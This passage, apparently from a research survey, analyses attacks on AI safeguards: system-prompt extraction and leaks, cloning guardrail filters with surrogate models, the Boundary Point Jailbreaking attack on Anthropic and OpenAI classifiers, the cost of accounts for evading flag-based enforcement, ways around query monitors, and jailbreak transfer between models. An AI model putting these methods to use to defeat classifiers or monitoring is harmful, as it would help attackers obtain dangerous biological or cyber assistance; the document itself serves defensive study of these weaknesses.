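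Without a copy of the real prompt, researchers can only check whether separate attempts to extract it agree. In tests with known prompts, Zheng and colleagues found that agreement between attempts was closely correlated with accuracy (r = 0.94). Yet 11 of their 41 models named the wrong developer, and six of these never gave the right one, however the agent questioned them. This is probably because they had learned from text written by other companies' models. A model can therefore repeat the same false account of itself, so agreement alone does not prove that a leaked prompt is genuine.

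### Published and leaked prompts

Some companies have decided that their prompts need not be secret. Anthropic publishes current and past prompts for its Claude website and mobile apps, though Willison notes that it does not publish those for Claude Code or Claude Cowork. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian-language page dated November 9, gives the prompt publicly, so potential attackers can read it too.

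Other prompts became public against their owners' wishes. In 2023 users extracted the prompts of Snapchat's My AI and Microsoft's Bing Chat, including Bing Chat's hidden codename, "Sydney". Public collections now hold the prompts of more than 30 AI products, and over 137,000 users have bookmarked them on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Serpa and colleagues.

According to Analytics Vidhya's *Inside the Claude Fable 5 System Prompt*, Anthropic's official version of the Fable 5 prompt is a short core, while the leaked version also has the instructions for memory and tools. People who aren't attackers also read leaked prompts. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, used a leaked copy to see what Anthropic had changed in its product.

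It is much less clear whether publication has weakened any defense. Zheng and colleagues argue that a recovered prompt helps an attacker plan, because it can show which exceptions a model makes to its safety rules. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. A proper test would give two equally skilled groups the same model and number of attempts, and show the prompt to only one group. The experiment with MELON made this kind of comparison for a defense against prompt injection, but researchers do not seem to have done so for a system prompt.

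How much publishing a system prompt helps attackers probably depends on what the prompt is for. If a company relies on the prompt to list forbidden subjects and exceptions, publishing it gives attackers the policy. If separate classifiers do most of the blocking, the prompt contains little about how to get past them. Anthropic continues to publish its system prompts, which suggests that it considers the risk acceptable, but it could be wrong, and it chooses which parts to publish.

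OWASP advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. In its example, a bank chatbot's prompt mentions a daily transaction limit of $5,000. Someone who learns the limit may try to exceed it, but can succeed only if the bank relies on the chatbot to enforce it. Ordinary software should check the limit, and the prompt should not contain passwords. This advice applies to prompts Kerckhoffs's requirement that a system stay secure even if it is stolen. OWASP's 2026 list of risks extends the category for leaked prompts to any text that the operator hides from users and, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, renames it "hidden context exposure".

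### Reconstructing a filter

A filter has no text for a user to extract, so an attacker has to imitate its behavior. Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, tried this on ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3. As a stand-in, or surrogate, they used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model whose weights anyone can download. The surrogate answered thousands of prompts containing known jailbreaks or prompt injections. The researchers had the commercial chatbot rate each answer's safety and quality from 0 to 6, and trained the surrogate to produce answers with higher ratings. They then created new prompts similar to those on which the surrogate and the chatbot differed most, and repeated the process. They paid less than $85 for access to the chatbots, not counting their own computers.

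The reported rule-matching rate, above 0.92, comes from multiple-choice questions about values in nine areas of philosophy and ethics. It means that the surrogate usually chose the same answers as the chatbot. It does not measure how often both would block the same request, so it does not establish that the surrogate is a nearly complete copy of the filter. Two chatbots from different companies may also agree on many ethical questions without any copying.

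The training has a similar limitation, because it relies on the chatbot's ratings of answers supplied to it, and these may differ from the decisions of a separate classifier on the company's servers. The experiment therefore recovered something like the policy of the whole system and did not isolate any filter.

Yao and colleagues also measured how harmful the answers to jailbreak prompts were, which is closer to what an attacker cares about. The table gives the scores from two of their judges, the safety classifier LlamaGuard and the general model GPT-4o. Lower scores mean safer answers.

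| System copied | LlamaGuard, original | LlamaGuard, surrogate | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.025 | 0.201 | 0.170 | 0.375 |
| DeepSeek | 0.114 | 0.277 | 0.450 | 0.480 |
| Qwen3 | 0.054 | 0.294 | 0.390 | 0.520 |

The surrogate came close to DeepSeek in GPT-4o's scores, but in LlamaGuard's scores it was eight times as harmful as ChatGPT and more than five times as harmful as Qwen3. The surrogates complied with many jailbreaks that the originals resisted, so an attacker who tested jailbreaks on a surrogate would often wrongly expect them to work on the original.

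Even a surrogate that agreed with the real filter on 99% of requests could mislead an attacker about which requests will get through. Suppose the real filter would block 9,900 of 10,000 harmful requests and pass 100. If the surrogate is right 99% of the time on both groups, it passes 99 of the 100 requests that the real filter passes and 99 of the 9,900 that the real filter blocks. Half of the requests that pass the surrogate then fail on the real system. With 93% agreement on both groups, 88% of them fail.

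With the same figures, a request chosen at random gets through 1% of the time, one chosen with the 99% surrogate 50% of the time, and one chosen with the 93% surrogate 12% of the time. A rough copy can therefore save an attacker many attempts on the real system. The calculation assumes that the surrogate's mistakes are spread evenly, but an attacker who keeps rewording a request until the surrogate accepts it is likely to exploit those mistakes, because they are often the easiest way past the surrogate.

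Yao and colleagues did not establish how useful their surrogates would be for developing new jailbreaks. They tested transfer by training a surrogate on jailbreaks and testing it on prompt injections, and vice versa. To learn whether the surrogate was accurate enough near the decision boundary, they would have had to develop new jailbreaks on it and try them on ChatGPT. An attacker can also skip the surrogate and keep trying prompts on the real system.

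### Countermeasures and honest users

Yao and colleagues suggest that operators watch for suspicious series of queries, withhold or obscure some answers, and change the filter's policy over time. They tested none of these measures. Each makes a filter harder to copy, but honest users receive the same vague or changing answers as attackers.

An operator could give everyone the same short refusal and hide which component produced it. An attacker would still learn that his request failed. Naming the forbidden topic would add little, because he already knows what he was really asking for. A biologist whose harmless question resembles a dangerous one may not know why it was refused, so she can't decide whether to rephrase it, apply for special access or report a mistake. At the 0.05% rate at which Anthropic's newer classifiers flagged real traffic, a service with 10 million requests a day would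 issue 5,000 unexplained refusals daily.

Knowing the classifier's score would help an attacker much more than knowing the topic, because he could see whether each rewording brought him closer to the threshold. Naming the topic and withholding the score is therefore a sensible compromise. Anthropic similarly explains some of its blocks. Its published prompt for Opus 5 covers questions redirected to the model from Fable 5, so the model can tell users what happened.

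A deliberately weakened answer, like those from Anthropic's hidden safeguard on Fable 5, would hide from attackers whether a filter had been triggered, but it would also mislead honest users. Attackers who can test the answer, for example by running a program it contains, may still notice that it was weakened.

When the model itself decides whom to trust, strict secrecy can also keep information from users who are entitled to it. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025) tested whether models would give out confidential information only to users with the right password. GPT-4o, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly handled every direct request from users without the password. But the leading models often responded correctly to fewer than 85% of requests from users who were entitled to the information.

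Query limits slow reconstruction without making refusals vaguer. The surrogate's training set of jailbreaks had 3,600 prompts. If each account could send 100 suspicious requests a day, an attacker would need 36 days to send every prompt once from one account, or one day with 36 accounts. The limit's effectiveness therefore depends on whether the operator can recognize that the accounts belong together. Most customers would rarely reach the limit, but toxicologists and security researchers would reach it often because they send many requests that look suspicious.

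Inconsistent answers do more damage for less benefit. Suppose a filter reversed 10% of its decisions at random. An attacker who sent each request five times and went by the majority would be wrong less than 1% of the time. Meanwhile, the filter would refuse a tenth of the harmless requests it should allow and pass a tenth of the harmful ones it should block. An operator could limit the damage by reversing only decisions near the threshold, and could stop simple repetition by always giving the same text the same result, but an attacker could then average over slightly different wordings. Honest users would find that the chatbot answers a colleague's question and refuses their own nearly identical one, and neither they nor support staff could easily tell a deliberate reversal from a fault.

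## How far repeated queries get without knowledge of the design

An attacker who wants a harmful answer can keep changing his jailbreak and sending it to the real system until a version gets through. He doesn't need to reconstruct the filter or have a description of the defense, only a way to tell whether each change has helped. Until recently, defenders had good reason to think that a strong classifier would leave him no way to tell.

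### What a blocked request reveals

The limit of one bit per reply applies to this search too. If p is the chance that a request gets through, a reply that shows only whether the system blocked it carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, which is close to zero when the outcome is almost certain. A strong classifier blocks nearly every version of a clearly harmful request. If one version in a million gets through, each reply carries about 0.00002 bits, and 660,000 replies carry about 14 bits altogether. More likely than not, an attacker who sent that many would see nothing but refusals.

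Requests that sometimes get through are more informative, but small improvements are still hard to detect. Suppose one version of a jailbreak succeeds 1% of the time and a slightly better one 2%. By the usual statistical standards, the attacker has to try each about 2,300 times to be reasonably sure of noticing the difference, so 660,000 queries are enough for about 140 comparisons.

Most automated attacks use more information than whether the model refused. GCG needs the model's weights, others need the probabilities behind its outputs, and PAIR reads the model's written replies. An operator who returns only a refusal withholds all of these.

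### Boundary Point Jailbreaking

In February 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, showed that one bit of feedback per query can be enough to get past a classifier. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attack, BPJ, that produces text that stops the classifier from flagging a harmful question placed after it. Its only feedback is whether the classifier flagged each request.

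Attacks on image classifiers had already succeeded under the same restriction. In 2018, Brendel and colleagues published one that used only the classifier's final decision. Progress was easier to measure there because the attacker could see how much the altered picture still differed from the original. When a jailbreak is blocked, the attacker can't see how close it came to working. Davies and colleagues' main achievement was to get useful information from the replies anyway.

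The attack targeted two commercial systems that guard against biological misuse: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. Success was measured by asking the guarded models biology questions that had not been used to develop the attack, and scoring each answer by how many of the required technical details it contained.

| | Anthropic's classifiers | OpenAI's input classifier |
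|---|---|---|
| Version attacked | November 27, 2025 | November 6–7, 2025 |
| Queries to develop the attack | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost of the queries | $330 | $210 |
| Average score without the attack | 0% | 0% |
| Average score with the attack | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Best of 50 tries per question | 39.9% | 94.3% |
| Average with further elicitation | 68% | not reported |
| Best score with further elicitation | 80.4% | not reported |

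Further elicitation means using simple follow-up techniques, such as asking again, to get a fuller answer from a model once the classifier has been bypassed. The large gain from it suggests that the first score for Anthropic's system was low partly because the answers lacked detail.

A score of 25.5% means that the average answer contained about a quarter of what the graders were looking for, not that a quarter of the attacks succeeded. The averages leave out attempts that the classifier blocked or the main model refused, and would be lower if they included them. The scores don't show which company had the better defense, because Davies and colleagues used different questions for each.

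Even so, Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met the company's standard for a universal jailbreak. In the earlier public test of a version of these classifiers, people found one such jailbreak in about 3,700 hours.

The number of queries BPJ needed is also some evidence of the classifiers' strength. It needed 25,000 to 30,000 queries against a much simpler classifier, a small language model prompted to block harmful requests, and more than 20 times as many against the commercial systems. Random guessing failed even against the simple classifier, so many queries are not enough without a good way to use them.

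Anthropic's researchers later ran the attack themselves in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), using 25 harmful biology requests on Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Depending on the model, the classifier failed to block 23 to 25 of the requests (92% to 100%), a difference of only two requests.

Zhu and colleagues mainly tested whether jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. Defenders had some reason to hope so, because many jailbreaks disguise a request in a code that the model has to decipher while it works on the answer. Across 28 jailbreaks, the small model Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy on tests of biology knowledge and reasoning, but Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it could think at length. With complex codes that often got past the classifier, the models lost roughly a third of their accuracy. With BPJ, the three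 guarded models lost less than 5%, probably because BPJ leaves the question unchanged. The test questions were harmless, so extending these results to dangerous questions is an inference.

### The conditions of the test

The low prices in the table cover the queries but exclude the work of inventing the attack, which took Davies and colleagues months of research and development. According to UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026), a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. The published account omits some of the method, and experienced engineers who tried to work from it alone found they still had a lot to do.

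Anthropic designed its classifiers mainly to resist less skilled attackers with smaller query budgets, most of whom could not have built BPJ in early 2026. This protects the classifiers, but only temporarily, because anyone with a working program can run it again for a few hundred dollars or give it to someone else. A talented human attacker, by contrast, has to spend time on every new jailbreak.

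BPJ also attacks only the classifier. To get past the main model's own refusals, the researchers used a simple jailbreak that a person had found, so "fully automated" describes only the attack on the classifier. UK AISI considers such jailbreaks much easier to develop than attacks on the classifiers, so this qualification matters less than the development time.

The most important condition was that the researchers' accounts were exempt from enforcement. A normal account that repeatedly triggered a weapons classifier would probably have been closed long before the attack was finished. The experiment therefore measured how well the classifiers hold up against an attacker with unlimited queries, which ordinary customers are not supposed to have.

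Both companies had kept their classifiers' weights and scores secret, but the attack needed neither. The researchers already knew something about such systems, since UK AISI's team had been testing leading companies' safeguards for two years and Anthropic had published much of its design. But the program used only the replies, so keeping more of the design secret would not have removed any information it relied on.

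The secrets may still have hindered the attack without preventing it. An attacker with the classifiers' scores might have needed far fewer queries, but nobody has published a matching attack for comparison. Withholding the scores may therefore have made the attack easier to detect, since an operator can see hundreds of thousands of suspicious requests.

### How many accounts an attack would take

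The number of accounts an attacker needs depends on how many flags, or triggered classifier alarms, the operator tolerates. Let Q be the number of queries, f the share that the classifier flags, and b the number of flags after which the operator closes an account. The attacker needs about

fQ/b

accounts. As an illustration, suppose the classifier flags half of the 660,000 queries and the operator closes an account after 100 flags. The attack then produces 330,000 flags and uses up about 3,300 accounts. Davies and colleagues did not publish the share of flagged queries, so the half is an assumption. With a tenth flagged, the attacker would need 660 accounts, and with nine tenths, 5,940.

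Opening an account usually requires a phone number that can receive a code. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) reports what sellers charge to pass this check with someone else's number. For a US number, the price averaged $0.26 over a year. The table applies this price to the example.

| Flags before closure | Accounts needed | Cost of phone checks |
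|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33,000 | $8,580 |
| 100 | 3,300 | $858 |
| 1,000 | 330 | $86 |
| 10,000 | 33 | $9 |

At $0.10 per British phone number, 3,300 accounts would cost $330, the same as the queries. At $4.93 per Japanese number, they would cost more than $16,000, but an attacker can choose the country unless the operator restricts it. These prices are averages over many online platforms and may not hold for AI companies, which can also ask for a payment card or an identity document. Purchased numbers also do not always work. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large seller's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%.

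An organized group could obtain a few thousand accounts, though a curious individual could not. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models. A single reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, replaced those that Anthropic closed, and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. A group with such a network would have enough accounts for the second-strictest threshold in the table and nearly enough for the strictest.

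These laboratories had an easier task. Their requests were mostly about programming and reasoning, and many would have looked harmless one at a time, but BPJ sends requests that the classifier flags as dangerous. The service in the earlier example receives 10 million requests a day and normally flags 0.05% of them, or about 5,000. An attack that raised 330,000 flags over a month would add 11,000 a day and more than triple the total. The operator could notice this without knowing which accounts belonged together. Spread over a year, the attack would add only about 900 flags a day, or 18%, which might look like a change in what customers ask about.

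The speed of the attack matters as much as the threshold for closing accounts. At ten queries a second, 660,000 queries take a little over 18 hours. If a company closes accounts after 100 flags but counts the flags only once a day, an attacker could finish with a single account before the next count. A rate limit prevents this, but does little against someone who already has many accounts. In the main example, each of the 3,300 accounts sends only 200 queries, so a limit of 100 queries a day per account would stretch the attack to two days.

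Flag counts are less reliable for stolen accounts. The thief doesn't have to pay for phone verification, and the account's history of normal use makes a few dozen flags look like an exception. Closing the account also locks out its innocent owner. But the owner may notice the strange activity and report it, whereas an account the attacker created has no other owner to do so.

Shared accounts create a different problem, because many businesses build products on a company's model and send all their customers' requests through one account. At the 0.05% rate, a business with 10,000 users who each send 50 harmless requests a day would collect about 250 flags daily and reach 100 in less than ten hours. The operator cannot sensibly apply the same limit to this account as to a private one. But a higher limit would let an attacker among those users draw more flags without being noticed, unless the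 business tells the operator which user sent each request.

False alarms also limit how strict the rule can be for individuals. Someone who sends 50 ordinary requests a day would have about nine flags a year. She would not reach a lifetime limit of 100 for over a decade, but with a limit of 10 she would lose her account in just over a year. A biologist whose work sets off the classifier 5% of the time would reach 10 flags in four days and 100 in forty. An operator can let old flags expire, but this helps patient attackers. It can also have a person look at the requests before closing an account, but this takes time.

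A more cautious classifier may stop more jailbreaks, but it also flags more requests from honest users, which makes an attacker's flagged requests harder to find. Anthropic says its cybersecurity classifiers deliberately block a "safety margin" of harmless or low-risk requests to be surer of catching the harmful ones, and that it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

The calculation also shows how secrecy and monitoring can support each other. If an attacker who could see the classifier's scores needed only 6,600 queries, again with half of them flagged, he would need 33 accounts instead of 3,300. The figure of 6,600 is invented, but seeing the scores would plausibly reduce the number of queries needed. Hiding them would then be worthwhile because attackers would trigger more flags, provided that someone monitors those flags.

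### Monitoring whose rules are known

Davies and colleagues conclude that defenders need batch-level monitoring, because improving the classifier alone is unlikely to stop this kind of attack. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, an operator who relies on monitoring should also ask how well it would work against an attacker who knew its rules.

A limit on flags would work almost as well if it were published. An attacker who knows that the company closes accounts after 100 flags can stop using each one at 99, but he then needs 3,334 accounts instead of 3,300. If the count resets every month, he can reuse accounts and buy fewer, but the attack takes longer. The limit works by making each flag use up the attacker's money or time, and it still does so when he knows the rule.

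Rules for linking related accounts depend more on secrecy. Anthropic traced the three laboratories partly through internet addresses, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. An attacker who knew exactly which signals the company checked, and how closely they had to match, could try to vary them. Timing is easy to change, but getting payment cards in thousands of different names is expensive. Anthropic has described these signals publicly only in general terms.

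Research on image classifiers is less encouraging. Attacks that rely on repeated queries send many similar pictures, so several defenses keep a record of past queries. When a new query is too similar to an earlier one, some defenses reject it and others close the account. Blacklight's designers had reported that no attack succeeded against their defense.

In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) tested four such defenses, three for images and one for detecting malicious software. Their attacker did not know which defense was in place, or whether there was one. The attacker used the monitor's rejections and account closures to learn which queries it would allow, and adjusted later queries to fit. The best attacks' success rate rose from close to 0% against the strongest defense to almost 100% against all four. The attacks still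 mostly succeeded after Feng and colleagues changed the defenses in several ways. They consider the defense that only closes accounts trivial to break, because new accounts are cheap.

The attacker did not know the monitors' rules at the start, but this did not protect the monitors, because every rejection gave the attacker another one-bit answer, this time about the monitor instead of the classifier. An operator can make the rules harder to learn by waiting a few days before closing an account, but an attack that takes 18 hours will be over by then. The operator could instead slow suspicious accounts down at once and decide later whether to close them.

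More recent work has not reversed the result for images. In *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Ali, Azad and colleagues (2026) examined newer monitors whose designers claimed 100% robustness against repeated queries, and found weaknesses that tailored attacks could exploit. Randomly cropping and resizing the images only partly protected against these attacks, reducing their success rates by up to 26.5%. *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* treats the trade-off between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms as a basic limit of these defenses. A monitor that counts more pairs of queries as similar catches more attackers but also flags more innocent users who happen to send similar queries.

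These monitors looked at little besides the queries. An AI company also sees payments, addresses and each account's history, and the requests BPJ needs are conspicuous for their content as well as their similarity to each other. The image results therefore give reason to doubt one kind of rule, but they don't predict how well batch-level monitoring in general would work. A direct test would give two attack teams a realistic budget for accounts, tell only one of them the monitoring rules, and apply normal enforcement to both. The published BPJ experiments did not include enforcement.

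### Countermeasures and newer models

Davies and colleagues told both companies about the attack at least six weeks before publishing it. Anthropic and OpenAI each reproduced it with UK AISI and developed countermeasures, which they have not described in detail. Anthropic shared three early findings about changes to the classifiers themselves:

- Probes, which read the main model's internal activity, may resist the attack better than classifiers that read text.
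- Training a classifier on texts that BPJ has found may help it recognize new ones.
- Choosing at random between two similar classifiers for each request may help, even though BPJ can beat either of them alone.

All three are preliminary. The random choice is the most relevant to secrecy, because the operator could announce that the choice is random and each choice would still be unpredictable. Like other randomized defenses, it does little against repeated tries. A text that beats only one of the two classifiers has a 7/8 chance of getting through at least once in three tries. Any lasting benefit would have to come from making the search harder, since the attacker could no longer tell whether a change to the text or a different classifier had caused a different result. Davies and colleagues did not test BPJ against defenses with much randomness.

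Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that better classifiers had not solved the problem by May 2026. They scored the attack with the latest classifier Anthropic had deployed, which missed nearly everything. They did not test monitoring or account closures, so their figures show how the classifier performs without those defenses.

Both companies now list such defenses among their protections. OpenAI says its safeguards against cyberattacks for GPT-5.5 include a conversation monitor, enforcement against individual users, and wider access for people it trusts. Anthropic supplements the classifiers on Fable 5 with access controls and offline monitoring, which examines traffic after the fact. Neither company has published how many queries a determined attacker could send before these measures stopped them.

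Anthropic has also proposed a scale for rating the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks. One of its four components is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A jailbreak that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted researcher keeps confidential, scores zero on this component, and one that is already public gets the full score. BPJ would therefore have been rated less severe before its publication than after, although the classifiers were equally vulnerable to it both times. Such a rating is reasonable for deciding how urgently to respond today, but it can become outdated as soon as a technique is published.

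Experts have continued to break newer models quickly. According to the news site The Decoder, UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request in the test, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites Anthropic's report that UK AISI jailbroke Fable 5 within hours for single questions and within days for longer tasks.

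CNAS credits BPJ with starting an era of easier jailbreak discovery, but does not say that the institute used BPJ on GPT-5.5 or Fable 5. Some of the world's most practiced attackers did the six hours of work, and others would need longer. These tests also concerned cybersecurity, where classifiers have to let more through than they do for biological weapons. The tests are better evidence that new models still have universal jailbreaks than of what an outsider with ordinary accounts could achieve.

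Anthropic reports that it has found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, the highest level on its scale, for the later Fable 5.1. Independent confirmation may become harder. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported in September that the two companies would not give UK AISI access to test new models. An outside team that used ordinary accounts instead would face bans and limits that the BPJ researchers did not face. Its attempt would test monitoring more realistically, but if the attempt failed, the team could not tell whether the classifier had become stronger or the company had closed the team's accounts in time.

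## Attacks carried over from substitute systems

Boundary Point Jailbreaking sent at least 660,000 queries to each system it attacked, enough for an operator who watches for suspicious traffic to notice. A transfer attack hides the search for a jailbreak from the operator. The attacker develops the jailbreak on a surrogate, a system he controls, and sends only the finished version to the target.

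If this works, hiding the target's design does little, because the attacker needs only a surrogate that makes some of the same mistakes. Monitoring also has little to detect, since an attacker whose 40 requests are all flagged is still well below the limit of 100 flags in the earlier example. How much operators should worry therefore depends on how often jailbreaks transfer, and between which systems.

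### Why a jailbreak for one model works on another

Models trained on similar data tend to respond similarly to the same input, even if they compute the response in different ways. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple example to show how this can let attacks carry over from one model to another. A network turns an input x into a list of numbers, its internal representation φ(x), and outputs the weighted sum w · φ(x). A second network uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. The two changes cancel out, so both networks give the same output for every input, and any attack that alters the input affects them equally.

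By contrast, an attack that adds a change δ directly to the representation shifts the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ. If Q is a random rotation and the representation has H numbers, the best such attack on the first network has an effect on the second that is, on average, only about √(2/(πH)) as large. For H = 4,096, that is a little over 1%.

Customers of a hosted chatbot can attack it only through its inputs, and attacks of this kind can transfer between models. Gupta and colleagues developed text jailbreaks on pairs of models and tried them on 14 others. Success rates on the other models ranged from 0% to 100%, with some sign that the jailbreaks worked better between models built on the same language model. Attacks on internal representations mostly had no effect on other models.

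*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) mentions a related explanation suggested by research on image classifiers. Different models tend to learn the same "non-robust features", patterns that help with ordinary inputs but that an attacker can easily change. If this also holds for text, a company gains little by keeping its training data secret when public data contain similar patterns.

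Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, measured how similarly models represent prompts internally. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they found the 100 others that a model represents most similarly, and they counted two models as similar if these lists overlapped a lot. They then ran 10,329 jailbreak attempts on 20 open models and compared all the pairs. Jailbreaks that worked strongly on one model were more likely to work on another if the two were similar. No highly similar pair shared only a few weaknesses, though some dissimilar pairs also shared many.

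They also tested whether an attacker could make a surrogate more similar to its target. They trained three surrogates on their targets' answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. In the pair that changed most, the overlap rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs, jailbreaks developed on the trained surrogate worked better on the target than those developed on the original surrogate.

Monitoring is less likely to detect this attack because training the surrogate required no harmful requests to the target. Anthropic's newer classifiers flag 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so 52,000 harmless questions would raise about 26 flags. However, the surrogate's similarity to the target stopped rising well before training ended, so further training may not increase it. The targets were also open models with at most 27 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial models.

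### Models with a public ancestor

Many companies take a model with publicly available weights and fine-tune it, or train it further, for their own purposes. They may keep the result private, but an attacker can still practice on the original. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *One Leak Away* with eight open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each for five ordinary kinds of task, such as programming and arithmetic, and attacked the results without sending them any trial queries.

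The table gives success rates averaged over the eight models. The first three rows use GCG. The last row uses Tan and colleagues' method, which also uses other fine-tuned versions of the same base model to learn which jailbreaks are likely to survive fine-tuning. An attacker could make such versions himself.

| What the attacker had | Method | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the fine-tuned model | GCG | 50% |
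| Weights of its public base model | GCG | 22% |
| Weights of several public models, base unknown | GCG | 13% |
| Weights of its public base model and other versions of it | Tan and colleagues' method | 76% |

Keeping the fine-tuned weights private cut GCG's success rate by more than half. But the better method succeeded more often using the public base model than GCG did using the private weights, so the benefit of privacy depended heavily on the attacker's method.

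*Snare* (2026), which proposes a defense against GCG-style attacks, reports a different result. Jailbreaks developed on a base model failed on a version adapted with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights. The purpose of the training may explain the difference. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models for ordinary tasks, not to remove existing weaknesses, but a developer can also train a model specifically to resist inherited jailbreaks, as Sophos did with salting.

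### Transfer to the leading commercial models

Recent attempts to carry automated attacks from small open models to the best-defended commercial ones have mostly failed. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) used GCG to develop prompt injections on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The injections worked about 25% to 36% of the time on other Qwen models, some of them much larger, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception, where they worked up to 7.7% of the time.

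Image jailbreaks did no better in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026). GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 24% of the test requests without an attack and 26% with an image developed on a small surrogate. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 30% to 20%. Altered images can transfer, though, when the goal is to make a model misread what they show. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of 69% on Claude 4.6 and 77% on Claude 4.7 for such attacks, which do not have to overcome the model's training to refuse.

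Other text attacks have done better than GCG. In *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026), every earlier method tested on GPT-5 scored 0%, but a new one that focuses on the text's meaning reached 18.67%, and 46.67% on the older GPT-4.1. A defense that stops every known transfer attack may therefore still fail against the next one. Fixed collections of attacks similarly made several defenses look perfect in Nasr and colleagues' tests.

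*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reports the highest recent transfer rate. Of 40 attacks developed on the open model gpt-oss-120b, 36 worked unchanged on GPT-4o mini, although only 11 produced answers with the maximum harm score. OpenAI made both models, and they may share training data or methods, although the paper treats them as different model families. GPT-4o mini is also a small model from 2024.

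Attacks developed on one model can fail on a closely related one. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) developed attacks on the memory of AI agents using GPT-5 mini and tried them on GPT-5. The success rate fell from 80% to 70% with one way of storing memories, but from 85% to zero with another, probably because the second required more precisely formatted attacks.

In September 2026, CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* introduced an interview with Matt Fredrikson, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who heads the security company Gray Swan AI. The introduction mentions jailbreaks found on small open models that "transferred straight to frontier systems", but gives no figures and names no study. It probably refers to the paper that introduced GCG, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which Fredrikson wrote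 with Andy Zou, Zifan Wang and Zico Kolter. The jailbreaks they developed on two versions of the open model Vicuna worked 87.9% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 53.6% on GPT-4, but only 2.1% on Claude 2. This success was surprising, but it depended on the target, and the models are now several generations old.

Fredrikson is also a senior author of a newer paper that qualifies this result, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran a competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models, then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest target, worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had beaten the open model Qwen3 VL worked 25% to 64% of the time on other vulnerable models, but 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5.

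Attacks thus transferred well from hard targets to easy ones but poorly in the other direction. An attacker who practices on a weak open model may learn only tricks that stronger models already resist. The competition involved prompt injection, not jailbreaks. Participants could also reuse ideas that had worked on another model, which may have made transfer look more common than it is. Still, *ContextualJailbreak* found a similar pattern among open models: attacks developed on weaker models were less effective against the largest one.

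Using several surrogates can help an attack transfer. In *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026), adding a surrogate that divides text into tokens differently raised the success rate on GPT-4 from 12.2% to 22.0%. A jailbreak that has to work on several dissimilar models is less likely to depend on a quirk of any one.

Adam Gleave, who heads the research organization FAR.AI and worked on STACK, said in a 2026 interview that transfer has become harder as companies' private training methods have diverged (The Cognitive Revolution, *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*). He said that searches on the real system, such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking, have replaced it. His account fits the idea that similar training produces shared weaknesses.

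In FAR.AI's tests, attacks prepared in advance worked on some models but not others. Its researchers combined publicly available jailbreaks with a few of their own into about 1,500 attacks and did not adjust them in response to refusals. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all of them, but hundreds were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that breaking each of these two models cost less than $300. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The attacker needed no surrogate because someone else had already developed the jailbreak on the earlier model.

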